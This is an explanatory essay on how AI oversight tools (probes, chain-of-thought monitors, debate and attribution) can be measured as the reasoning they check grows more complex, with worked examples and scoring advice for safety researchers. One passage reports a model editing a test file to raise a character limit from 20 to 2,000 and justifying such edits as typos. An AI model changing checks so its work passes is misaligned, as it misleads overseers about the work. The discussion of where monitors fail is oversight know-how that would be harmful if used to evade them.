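# Measuring how AI oversight tools hold up as the reasoning they oversee becomes more complex

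## The question and the four kinds of oversight tool

An oversight tool is a method that people or weaker AI systems use to judge what an AI model is doing or whether its answer is right. Four kinds recur in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Probes look for a property in a model's internal numbers. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In debate, two models argue before a judge. Attribution traces an output back to its causes. Researchers have tested all four mostly on short, simple tasks.

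An experiment on city facts shows why that is a problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only a language model's internal activity. The probes are almost perfect on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but they do much worse on statements that involve counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where it makes almost no mistakes, has an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

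Can an oversight tool that has passed its tests on simple reasoning be trusted on complex reasoning? *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst harms people fear from AI, such as sabotage or a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require planning, but that existing tests of whether written reasoning is faithful typically use simple question answering. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that current techniques largely work on current systems. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of those techniques are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Taylor, writing for himself, suggested that overseers may be on "easy-mode" today.

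### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the city experiment, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers often read the activations at the last token of a statement, which can hold information from the whole statement.

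A forward pass is one trip through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The model then picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, however hard the question is.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the text can serve as working memory. Korbak and colleagues argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through this text. But a model can answer an easy question entirely in its activations, and either write no reasoning or write several paragraphs that its answer does not depend on.

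### The four tools

A probe takes a model's activations, usually from one layer and one token, and outputs a score for a property that the researcher chose in advance, such as the truth of a statement. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Poulis and colleagues use the form p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the list of activations, μ is the average of h over the training examples, w is the list of weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe fails when it ranks cases that have the property no higher than cases that lack it. It can also fail less visibly, by scoring well but adding nothing to what a reader could get from the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes to detect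 whether a model's written security analysis contained certain steps, such as tracing how data flows through a program. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that had only the text did about as well.

A CoT monitor is a model or a person who reads the chain of thought to detect a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as tampering with the tests it was supposed to pass. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compare monitors that see the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or the whole record. The monitor predicts whether the property is present, and a developer can use that prediction to block an action or send it for review. The monitor fails when it misses the property or raises a false alarm. Guan and colleagues stress that the result depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model reasons openly in French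 and the monitor cannot read French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor, even though the chain of thought contains all the information needed.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be far less capable than either model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treat as an empirical question. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer to the same judge.

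Debate fails when the judge reaches the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong solution is the worse error in training, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In earlier experiments, summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let their consultant argue for its own answer, which makes the comparison with debate fairer.

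Attribution takes an output and a list of possible causes, such as words in the prompt, sentences in the chain of thought, or features inside the model, and assigns each a share of the responsibility. The shares are wrong if they do not match what happens when someone intervenes, so that changing a part with a large share leaves the answer the same, or changing a part with a small share overturns it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports such an intervention on written reasoning. When the experimenters altered the chain of thought, models still reached the right answer on easy tasks but followed the altered text on hard ones, even where it was wrong. An attribution method that credited the written steps equally on easy and hard tasks would be wrong about the easy ones.

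The same check works on activations. Li and colleagues gave a model exam questions with and without a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. They then copied activations from the clean run into the misled run, a technique known as activation patching, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

R = (m_patched − m_misled) / (m_clean − m_misled)

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the correct option over the one the expert supposedly endorsed. An R of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the margin, and 0 means that they made no difference. In seven tests, the researchers found no compact site that controlled the effect. An initial scan identified promising sites, but they did not replicate on new cases. The cause may be spread through the network, or patching may be too coarse to find it.

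### Why a score falls

If a tool's score drops as the reasoning gets more complex, the model may have stopped computing the property the tool looks for, or it may compute it in a form the tool cannot read. It is also possible that the evidence reaches an overseer who cannot follow it. The score looks the same in each case, but the fixes are almost entirely different.

If the model never computes the property, no tool can recover it, however good the probe or monitor. For some purposes this is not a failure. A model that has not worked out whether a statement is true cannot knowingly lie about it, so a lie detector should stay at chance in such cases. The remedy is to exclude these cases from the tool's score, or to give the model more room to reason so that there is something to detect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025)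 excludes them by grading written reasoning only on tasks the model solved, because confused reasoning on tasks it can't solve reflects its abilities more than its transparency.

That filter is imperfect, because a wrong answer is poor evidence that the computation never happened. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many items a list contained. When the models answered incorrectly, a linear probe on their activations still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, against about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe did not work on list lengths outside its training range, so the models may represent a list's rough size rather than an exact count. Even so, discarding the wrong answers as cases of missing computation would have been a mistake in most cases.

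If the property exists but the tool cannot read it, the tool needs to be replaced or given access to something else. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from activations partway through their chains of thought. Linear probes did little better than chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and pool the activations across the whole passage, succeeded on the same models. A researcher who had used only linear probes could easily have concluded that the answer was not yet present in the activations.

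For a CoT monitor, the counterpart is reasoning that stays out of the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on what reading can add. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from the chain of thought over the prompt alone. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where Y is the property, Z the chain of thought, X the prompt, and I the mutual information, which measures how much the text reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. If that quantity is zero, so is the gain, however capable the monitor. The options then are to read the activations, or to train the model to put more of its reasoning into words.

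An overseer who cannot follow the evidence needs a different kind of help. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so it had the evidence it needed. On one model's analyses, it gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the space it needed. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but two human experts rejected it because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character.

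Making the model's reasoning longer or more explicit would not have helped that jury, and Li and colleagues warn that researchers who blame the text for a monitor's mistakes will misdirect their effort. A stronger monitor, more time to think, or a tool that runs the supposed exploit might help. The jurors were models of the GPT-5.4 generation and earlier, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. Anwar and colleagues divide this kind of error into two types. A monitor may misread where the reasoning is heading, in which case researchers should adapt it to samples from the model it watches. Or it may understand the output but misjudge the property it is checking for, which calls for a more capable monitor or clearer instructions.

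Emmons and colleagues offer a simple first check on whether a CoT monitor's problem is likely to be missing reasoning or text that is hard to follow. They score coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, separately from legibility, meaning whether a human can follow it. High scores on both don't rule out a problem, because an argument can be easy to read and still be wrong, as the one about null characters was.

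Debate can have several of these problems at once. It did not help in two of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little useful to tell them. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Because both problems occurred in the same pairings, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

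The city result also has more than one possible cause. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scores 0.82, so the two-city probe's score of 0.57 is at least partly due to its missing information that a linear probe can find. It is unknown why the better probe falls short of 1. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the questions, and they cannot rule out that it stores the answer in a form no linear probe would detect.

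### The steps of a degradation study

A degradation study measures how a tool's score changes as the reasoning it oversees becomes more complex. It has five steps, and the order matters.

1. Choose a measure of complexity. It should put tasks in order before anyone runs the tool; otherwise "complex" comes to mean "whatever the tool got wrong". The city experiment uses the number of operations needed to check a statement.

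2. Build a graded task set, a family of tasks that differ, as far as possible, only in their level of complexity. This is harder than it sounds. A longer list of cities also makes a longer sentence, and a probe may be reacting to the length.

3. Score the tool at every level, next to a simple baseline and the model's own accuracy. The baseline shows whether the tool adds anything. The model's accuracy gives a first, imperfect indication of whether the property was there to be found.

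4. Fit a degradation curve, which plots the tool's score against complexity. Two levels are not enough. For probes trained and tested on lists of the same length, almost all the loss came between two cities and three, with little more up to five, and a straight line drawn between the two ends would have hidden the drop.

5. Predict a score for harder tasks or stronger models that played no part in the fit, and then run the test. The horizontal axis can also be the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the overseer and the model overseen. Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in four oversight games, and Elasky and colleagues summarise the outcome: success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. A forecast along either axis is worth most where people can no longer check the answers themselves, and those are also the cases in which it is hardest to find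 out whether the forecast was right.

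## Choosing a measure of complexity

The experiment on city facts ordered its statements by the number of operations needed to check them. The order might have been different if it had been based on how long people took on each statement, or how often the model got it wrong. Four of the measures below come from analysing the task, and the other three from watching people or models solve it.

| Measure | What it captures | How to obtain it |
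|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Total work | Write out a procedure for the task and count its steps |
| Number of facts to combine | How much separate information the answer draws on | Count the facts while building the question, or ask people to annotate them |
| Longest dependent chain | How many steps have to wait for one another | Draw the procedure as a graph and find its longest path |
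| Number of interacting features | How many inputs matter only in combination | Work it out from the rule that produces the label |
| Human solving time | Effort for a person | Time people, or ask an expert for an estimate |
| Fewest reasoning tokens | How much a reference model has to write to get the answer right | Shorten the model's reasoning until it fails |
| Overseen model's error rate | How hard the task is for that model | Run the model many times on each task |

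### Operations, chains and facts

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) counts steps by drawing a procedure as a computation graph. Each value is a node, and arrows run from the values used in a calculation to its result. In long multiplication, the inputs are the digits of the two numbers, and the calculations are one-digit multiplications, sums and carries. The number of calculated nodes is the number of operations. The longest path from an input to the answer is the longest dependent chain, which the paper calls reasoning depth. The paper also divides the total number of nodes by the depth to get the average parallelism, a rough guide to how many values a solver could work out at the same time.

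Depth can be much smaller than total work. Adding 16 numbers always takes 15 additions, because each addition leaves one number fewer. A solver who adds in pairs can do eight additions at once, then four, then two, then one, for a depth of four rounds. A solver who keeps a running total has to do the 15 additions one after another, so the depth is 15. In general, adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions and at least log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

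Which of the two numbers matters depends on where the reasoning happens. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that a model that writes down one value at a time can work through a computation graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. A large enough model that feeds its activations back into itself without writing anything needs only a number of passes proportional to the graph's depth. For the 16 numbers, that means roughly 15 written steps or four passes. These proofs show what a suitably built model could do, and a trained model may do something else. Still, they explain why a CoT monitor and a probe may need different axes, since a task can require many more written steps while requiring hardly any more passes through the network.

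Both counts depend on the procedure. Dziri and colleagues use the school method of multiplication, in which the work for two N-digit numbers grows with N². *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) compares written reasoning based on that method with reasoning based on a faster one, in which the work grows only with N log N. A model might use either method or neither, so a count of operations means little unless the researcher names the procedure.

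Researchers should count the steps needed to determine the property that an oversight tool is meant to detect, which may take much less work than the full answer. For example, Dziri and colleagues point out that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Determining whether a product is odd therefore takes the same small amount of work whether the numbers have two digits or five, even though the one-digit multiplications in the full calculation rise from 4 to 25. If a probe for odd products had a flat curve across these problems, that would not show how well probes handle complexity.

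Many questions in ordinary language have no obvious procedure to draw, so researchers usually count the facts they combine instead. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", for instance, requires knowing roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used a set of such questions, each needing between one and five facts. The study used seven measures of hardness, including the number of reasoning steps, school grade, expert ratings and question length. The model tested, Llama 2 70B, did worse on harder questions by almost all of these measures, so each seems to capture something real. But the correlations between the measures were fairly low, so two studies that both vary difficulty may sort their questions quite differently.

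Counting facts overstates how much reasoning a question requires when the question has a shortcut. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to judge whether one point in a random network led to another. Each network had 24 points and 24 one-way links, and connected points were up to four links apart. The model reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but further tests suggested that it was mostly relying on how many links the two points had, rather than chaining up to four facts, one for each link. This shortcut works because well-connected points are more likely to be connected to each other.

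### Features and interactions

With the same number of inputs, a probe's task can be trivial or impossible, depending on how the inputs combine. For example, there are two possible labels for k features that are each on or off with equal probability.

Suppose the label is their parity, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows k − 1 of the features still has only 50/50 odds of guessing the label, because the last feature is equally likely to be on or off and determines the parity. A linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each feature, but no feature is informative by itself. If each feature is written as xᵢ = 1 or −1, the parity is the product x₁x₂…xₖ up to a sign, and for k of 2 or more its correlation with any single xᵢ is zero. A linear probe trained on enough examples therefore ends up with weights of zero and gives every case a probability of 50%.

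Now suppose the label is their AND, which is true only when all k are on. This label also depends on all k features, but a linear probe can get it right every time by counting the features that are on and checking whether the total is above k − ½. With three features, the total is 3 when the label is true and at most 2 when it is false. An axis that counted features would put parity and AND at the same level, although a linear probe is perfect on AND and useless on parity.

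Accuracy can be misleading in an experiment like this. If cases are sampled at random, the AND of ten features is true in only one case out of 1,024 on average, so a probe that always answers "no" is 99.9% accurate. Balancing the two classes or using AUROC avoids this problem. Very small parity tasks are also a little too easy. With two features, a hand-picked rule that answers "odd" whenever at least one feature is on is right in three of the four cases, though standard training would not find it.

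The argument applies to the features that the probe reads. If the model has already computed the parity and stored it along one direction in its activations, a linear probe can read it easily. The number of interacting features therefore predicts difficulty for a linear probe only where the model has not combined them or has stored the result non-linearly.

Abbe and colleagues define a more general measure, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of inputs that, together with a count of how often each token appears, give any useful information about the answer. They built a task in which this number has a known minimum. The input is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points, and the model has to determine whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so fewer than n links give no useful information, and the shortcut from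 the random networks no longer works. A model with 10 million parameters could not learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

Parity is less complex by this measure than by the probe's. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* notes that plain parity has a low globality degree, because the tally shows how many features are on, and that number determines the parity. The parity of a hidden subset of the features is still hard, because the tally covers all the features and doesn't show how many in the subset are on. A researcher who counts interactions therefore has to decide whether the overseer is given information such as the tally.

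### Three tasks, four orders

Three small puzzles show how much the choice of measure matters. The first two use a string of 16 random binary digits. In one, the solver must determine whether the number of ones is odd, and in the other, whether there are more ones than zeros. The third uses 16 boxes, each holding the number of another box, so that following the numbers visits every box before returning to the start. The solver must find the box reached after six steps from box 1. The counts below assume that the solver combines digits in pairs and opens boxes one at a time.

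| | Odd number of ones? | More ones than zeros? | Six steps through the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 15 | 16 | 6 |
| Longest dependent chain | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Linear reader of the raw inputs | No better than guessing | Perfect | Barely better than guessing |
| Written reasoning in an idealised model | None, however long the string | Grows with the string | Grows with the steps, not the boxes |

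The box puzzle has the fewest operations but the longest chain. A linear reader can rule out the box that box 1 points to and the one that points back to box 1, but it can't follow the pointers from box to box. Parity is the hardest of the three for a linear reader but needs the least written reasoning, while the question of whether there are more ones than zeros is the easiest and needs the most.

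The last row comes from Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. They model a language model as able to carry only a limited amount of information from the earlier part of a text to the later part each time it produces a token. Parity needs only one bit, which records whether the count so far is odd or even. Comparing ones with zeros takes a running count, which needs more bits as the string grows. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, under this limit, the reasoning has to grow at least in proportion to the string. In their experiments, the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the string's length.

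A researcher who picked an axis after seeing the results could make almost any of these puzzles the "complex" one.

### Measures taken from people and models

Human solving time works for tasks that are hard to draw as a graph, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and it gives very different tasks a common unit. It is also the unit for no-CoT time horizons, which measure how long a task can be before a model can no longer do it without writing out its reasoning. But the things that slow people down differ from those that slow models down. Long multiplication takes a person several minutes, much of it spent writing, and a task may take hours mainly because there is a lot to read. In January 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported no convincing link between how long tasks take people and how easy it is to monitor an AI agent doing them, but its task set was very small.

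Human success rates are another option, and they may stay valid for longer than ratings based on models' performance. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how difficult a problem was. The best correlation between predicted and rated difficulty was 0.88 for maths contest problems rated by people's performance, and 0.58 for school maths problems rated by language models' performance. The two sets contained different problems, so the source of the ratings may not explain the whole gap. As a small model improved through further training in maths, the probe for human-based difficulty got better and the one for model-based difficulty got worse, so ratings from one generation of models may be out of date for the next.

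The fewest reasoning tokens a model needs to answer a question correctly is a more direct measure of how much reasoning it has to write out. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) estimated this minimum by giving models the same maths questions under 31 different instructions, such as "be concise" or "only use numbers or equations". For each question and model, they looked for the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens. It was wrong whenever it used fewer, and right under all but two of the instructions that led it to use more.

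Across five models and three sets of problems, thresholds like this sorted right answers from wrong ones about 90–97% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they then scored it on. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also count as perfect fits, but they reveal very little about where the threshold is. The estimated threshold may also be too high, because shorter reasoning that none of the 31 instructions produced might have worked.

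The length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of complexity. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off several models' reasoning after each line and made them answer immediately. They define a question's difficulty as the length of the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that lets the model answer correctly. On questions about images and diagrams, the models could often answer correctly before writing anything, but still wrote many lines.

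This method gives the model many chances to be right by luck, because every cut allows another guess and a random guess on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the explanation. If answers were changing at random, models should lose a correct answer more often on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, but the rates were 11% and 24%, respectively. Requiring the right answer in several samples at each cut would still be safer.

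Length can also distort the tool's measurements. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly a model's activations travel from the start of its reasoning to the end. After correcting for length, they found that the paths were more direct on harder problems. Without the correction, the paths had seemed less direct, because harder problems produce longer reasoning and longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. Any study of long reasoning should record the reasoning's length and check whether length alone could produce its results.

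The overseen model's error rate is the easiest measure to obtain but the worst choice for the horizontal axis. When the model fails a task, it may never have computed the property, so the tool's score could fall as the error rate rises even if the tool detected everything the model did compute. The error rate can't distinguish between tasks that the model always solves, however different they are. It also rises with factors unrelated to reasoning, such as obscure facts, unclear wording and mistakes in the answer key.

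Pooling many models removes some of the circularity. Gjølbye and colleagues ran 32 models and fitted a Rasch model, a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring tests taken by people:

P(model j solves problem i) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the problem's difficulty. The difficulties correlated only moderately with existing labels: 0.55 with ratings on the programming site Codeforces, 0.42 with the levels in a set of maths problems, and 0.56 with the number of conditions in logic puzzles. Even a carefully estimated error rate therefore can't be used interchangeably with the size of the puzzle.

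### The task, the computation and the capability gap

The measures so far describe a task or a model's success at it, not the model's internal computation. The capability gap compares the overseer with the model it oversees. Replacing a CoT monitor with a weaker one widens this gap without changing the task or the overseen model's computation. A study that gives harder tasks to stronger models changes the task, the computation and the gap together, so readers can't tell which change lowered the tool's score.

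There is evidence that a question with more steps does not make a model compute more deeply. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers computed for later tokens. From this they calculated a depth score, which rises when later layers matter more. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score did not rise for questions that chained more facts or for harder maths problems. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect.

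In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found much the same on a wider range of tasks, from everyday sentence completion through school maths to a national maths contest. They looked for the layer at which a model stops replacing information in its activations and starts strengthening what is already there. In a 64-layer model, this happened at layers 43, 46 and 43 on the three tasks. They warn that some of their other measures are unstable. By one of those measures, the change in a smaller model came at layers 20, 1 and 24, and the result of layer 1 seems implausible.

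Hard questions may still take extra computation. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work over more tokens without using more layers in any single pass. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps. But a researcher can't assume that adding a fact to a question adds a step inside the model. If a probe scores equally well on questions with two, three and four facts, it may remain accurate as complexity grows, or the computation it reads may not have changed.

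A task's complexity also varies between models, because a stronger model may recall what a weaker one has to work out. "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" combines two facts, but a model that was trained on the question, or on the two facts side by side, can produce "New Delhi" in one step. Similarly, some people remember the answer to 25 × 16 and don't need to calculate it. Dziri and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3, which they trained on multiplication and other puzzles. Its success on new problems came partly from having seen the same pieces of the calculation during training.

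This can make a tool look better than it is. If a monitor does badly on four-step tasks with one model but well on the same tasks with a stronger model, the monitor may have coped better with four-step reasoning, or the stronger model may have had only one step left to do. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a separate token threshold for each model, and Caldarella and colleagues likewise treat difficulty as specific to the model. However, the complexity scale then changes from one model to the next. For comparisons between models, it is better to fix the levels using one reference model, then re-estimate the difficulty for each overseen model and check that the levels stay in the same order.

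### Which measure suits which tool

For a probe, the number of interacting features is usually the best measure to start with, because a linear probe's limits are clearest there. If the property takes several steps to compute, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps leading to it is a good alternative, because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. The question should have the same number of words at every level of complexity.

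For a CoT monitor, the measure should track how much of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The fewest reasoning tokens a reference model needs is a reasonable choice, and later experiments similarly grade tasks by CoT necessity. The length of the longest chain of dependent steps can also work, but it has to be compared with how long a chain the model can complete without writing it out. One guide to that limit is opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes as a proxy for the step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

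Attribution needs tasks with known causes, so the natural measure of complexity is the number of facts to combine. The researcher can write the facts into the prompt and check whether the method attributes the answer to them. It's also important to record how the facts interact. If the answer is a parity, changing any single input flips it, so giving each input a small share of the responsibility badly understates each one's effect.

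A debate judge has to check an argument, often with limited time and skill. The number of operations in the argument is a good measure of its complexity when researchers can count them. For realistic tasks, the time humans take to solve the task is a fallback. The capability gap between debater and judge should be a separate variable, whether researchers measure it with Elo ratings (used to rank chess players) or another method. Researchers can separate the effects of complexity and the capability gap by varying the tasks with a fixed judge and debater, then varying the judge on a fixed set of tasks.

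For any of the tools, adding a second measure takes little extra work and guards against having chosen a poor one. Hase and colleagues recommend testing against several kinds of hardness, because the ones they compared overlapped so little. If a tool's score falls as the dependent chain gets longer but stays flat as the total number of operations rises, that narrows down what the tool can't handle, and the researcher can build the next set of tasks around the chain.

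## Building graded tasks and scoring tools fairly

With a few changes, the box puzzle makes a simple graded task set. The 16 boxes still form a single loop, but now half are red and half are blue. The model has to give the number and colour of the box it reaches after k steps from box 1, and an oversight tool has to determine whether that box is red. Each level of complexity uses a different k.

### The task set

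Every level should have the same subject, wording and answer format. Otherwise a tool can sort the questions by how they look, as the probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) may have done. The researchers compared three types of reasoning (deducing from rules, generalising from observations, and choosing the best explanation), taking 250 questions for each type from a different existing test set. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy, but another probe identified the test set just as accurately. The questions in one set had two answer options, while those in the others had four.

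Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever in the activations reflected the test set, the number of options or the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains all of the original result, but the drop in accuracy doesn't establish this, because type and test set match one to one. Removing every trace of the test set also removes every trace of the type, even if the model does reason in three different ways. To find out what the probe detects, researchers would need questions of all three types on the same subjects and in the same format.

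Only one factor should change between difficulty levels. If harder box puzzles had more steps and more boxes, a falling score could be due to either. A researcher interested in both can vary them independently, for example by testing every number of steps with both 16 and 32 boxes.

The prompt should also stay the same length at every level. The box puzzle's prompt always lists all 16 boxes, however many the model needs. Questions that combine facts need extra, unused facts at the easier levels. The model's written reasoning will still usually get longer as the number of steps increases, and cutting it to a fixed length could remove steps a CoT monitor has to read. It's better to compare long and short reasoning within each level.

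Some shortcuts are easy to miss. In the box puzzle, 15 steps forward lead to the same box as one step back, so the "hardest" level would be nearly as easy as the first. Stopping at eight steps avoids this. The colour of box 1 also gives a slight clue to the answer. If box 1 is red, only seven of the other 15 boxes are red, so a tool that always guesses the opposite colour to box 1 is right 53% of the time. Using equal numbers of red and blue answers for each colour of box 1 removes this clue. To look for other shortcuts, researchers can train a simple classifier on surface features alone and check that it does no better than chance at any level. A shortcut may work only at the easiest level, as the one behind the two-city probe's high score seems to have done.

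The chance rate should also be constant across difficulty levels. If easy questions have two options and hard ones have four, a tool that has learned nothing will drop from 50% accuracy to 25%. In the box puzzle, half the answers are red at every level.

A less obvious requirement is that the label keep its meaning as tasks become more complex. OpenAI has released coding tests with limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet, so that a model can only pass by cheating. A LessWrong post, *evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open*... (2026), describes a task with a limit of 96 characters, calculated by dividing the length of a reference solution by 13.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. In another task the limit was 20 characters, and the model raised it to 2,000 in the test file before solving the problem. Models sometimes justify such edits by calling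 the limit a typo. If a study measured complexity by the strictness of the limit, a pass might reflect skill under looser limits and a loose reading of the instructions under stricter ones.

Finally, researchers should keep only the puzzles that the overseen model can solve, so that the tool doesn't lose marks for missing a colour the model never worked out. Lucky guesses weaken this filter. Suppose a model can follow the boxes to the end in 20% of puzzles and guesses in the rest. If it only had to give the colour, it would be right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. If it had to name one of 15 boxes instead, only about a fifth would be. Researchers can remove most of the remaining lucky guesses by requiring the right answer in several runs and renumbering the boxes each time. Without the renumbering, a model that tends to guess the same number could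 be right by luck in every run.

The filter needs adjusting for some properties. If a monitor has to detect a model that is deliberately underperforming, the check on what the model can solve has to use separate runs in which the model has no reason to underperform. If the tool predicts whether an answer is right, answers can't be filtered by whether they are right.

### When only hard questions remain

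Filtering also changes which questions are left at each level, and the same thing can happen as a long chain of thought goes on. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to predict, partway through a model's reasoning, whether its final answer to a maths problem would be right. Average accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, which looks like a degradation curve, even though accuracy barely changed among easy problems and hard problems taken separately. The model had already finished many of the easier problems, and only 566 of the 1,500 chains of thought were still going at 512 tokens.

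David also capped all reasoning at 512 tokens, so some of those last 566 answers may count as wrong only because the model reached the limit before finishing.

Mixing easy and hard problems can also raise a score. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.84 on all the problems together, but 0.77 on the easy ones and 0.72 on the hard ones. One of the two models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. A detector given only each problem's group, and no activations, would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77 for that model. Researchers should score each difficulty level separately and, when plotting scores against position in the text, use the same problems at every position.

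### Scores and base rates

The base rate, meaning how common a property is, often changes with task difficulty. For example, a model may cheat more often on hard tasks because it can't pass them any other way. A degradation study therefore needs a score that stays the same when only the base rate changes.

Accuracy doesn't meet this requirement. A monitor that catches half of all cheating and never raises a false alarm is 75% accurate if the model cheats in half its runs, and 99.5% accurate if it cheats in one run in 100.

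F1 has a similar problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, and the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. In *CoT monitorability*, yongzx (2026) explains the problem by rewriting F1 in terms of the base rate π and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of clean cases that the monitor leaves alone:

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·TPR + π + (1 − π)(1 − TNR))

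If a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are both 0.9, its F1 score is 0.90 when half the cases are positive, 0.64 when a tenth are, and 0.15 when one in 100 is. F1 falls even though the monitor is equally good at telling positive cases from negative ones. yongzx argues that the base rate is relevant to whether to trust the model, while TPR and TNR help show whether anyone can check it.

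AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares a random positive case with a random negative one. It suits probes, which give every case a numerical score. But it averages over all alarm thresholds, while a deployed tool has to use a single threshold. It is also less suited to the many CoT monitors that give only a yes or a no.

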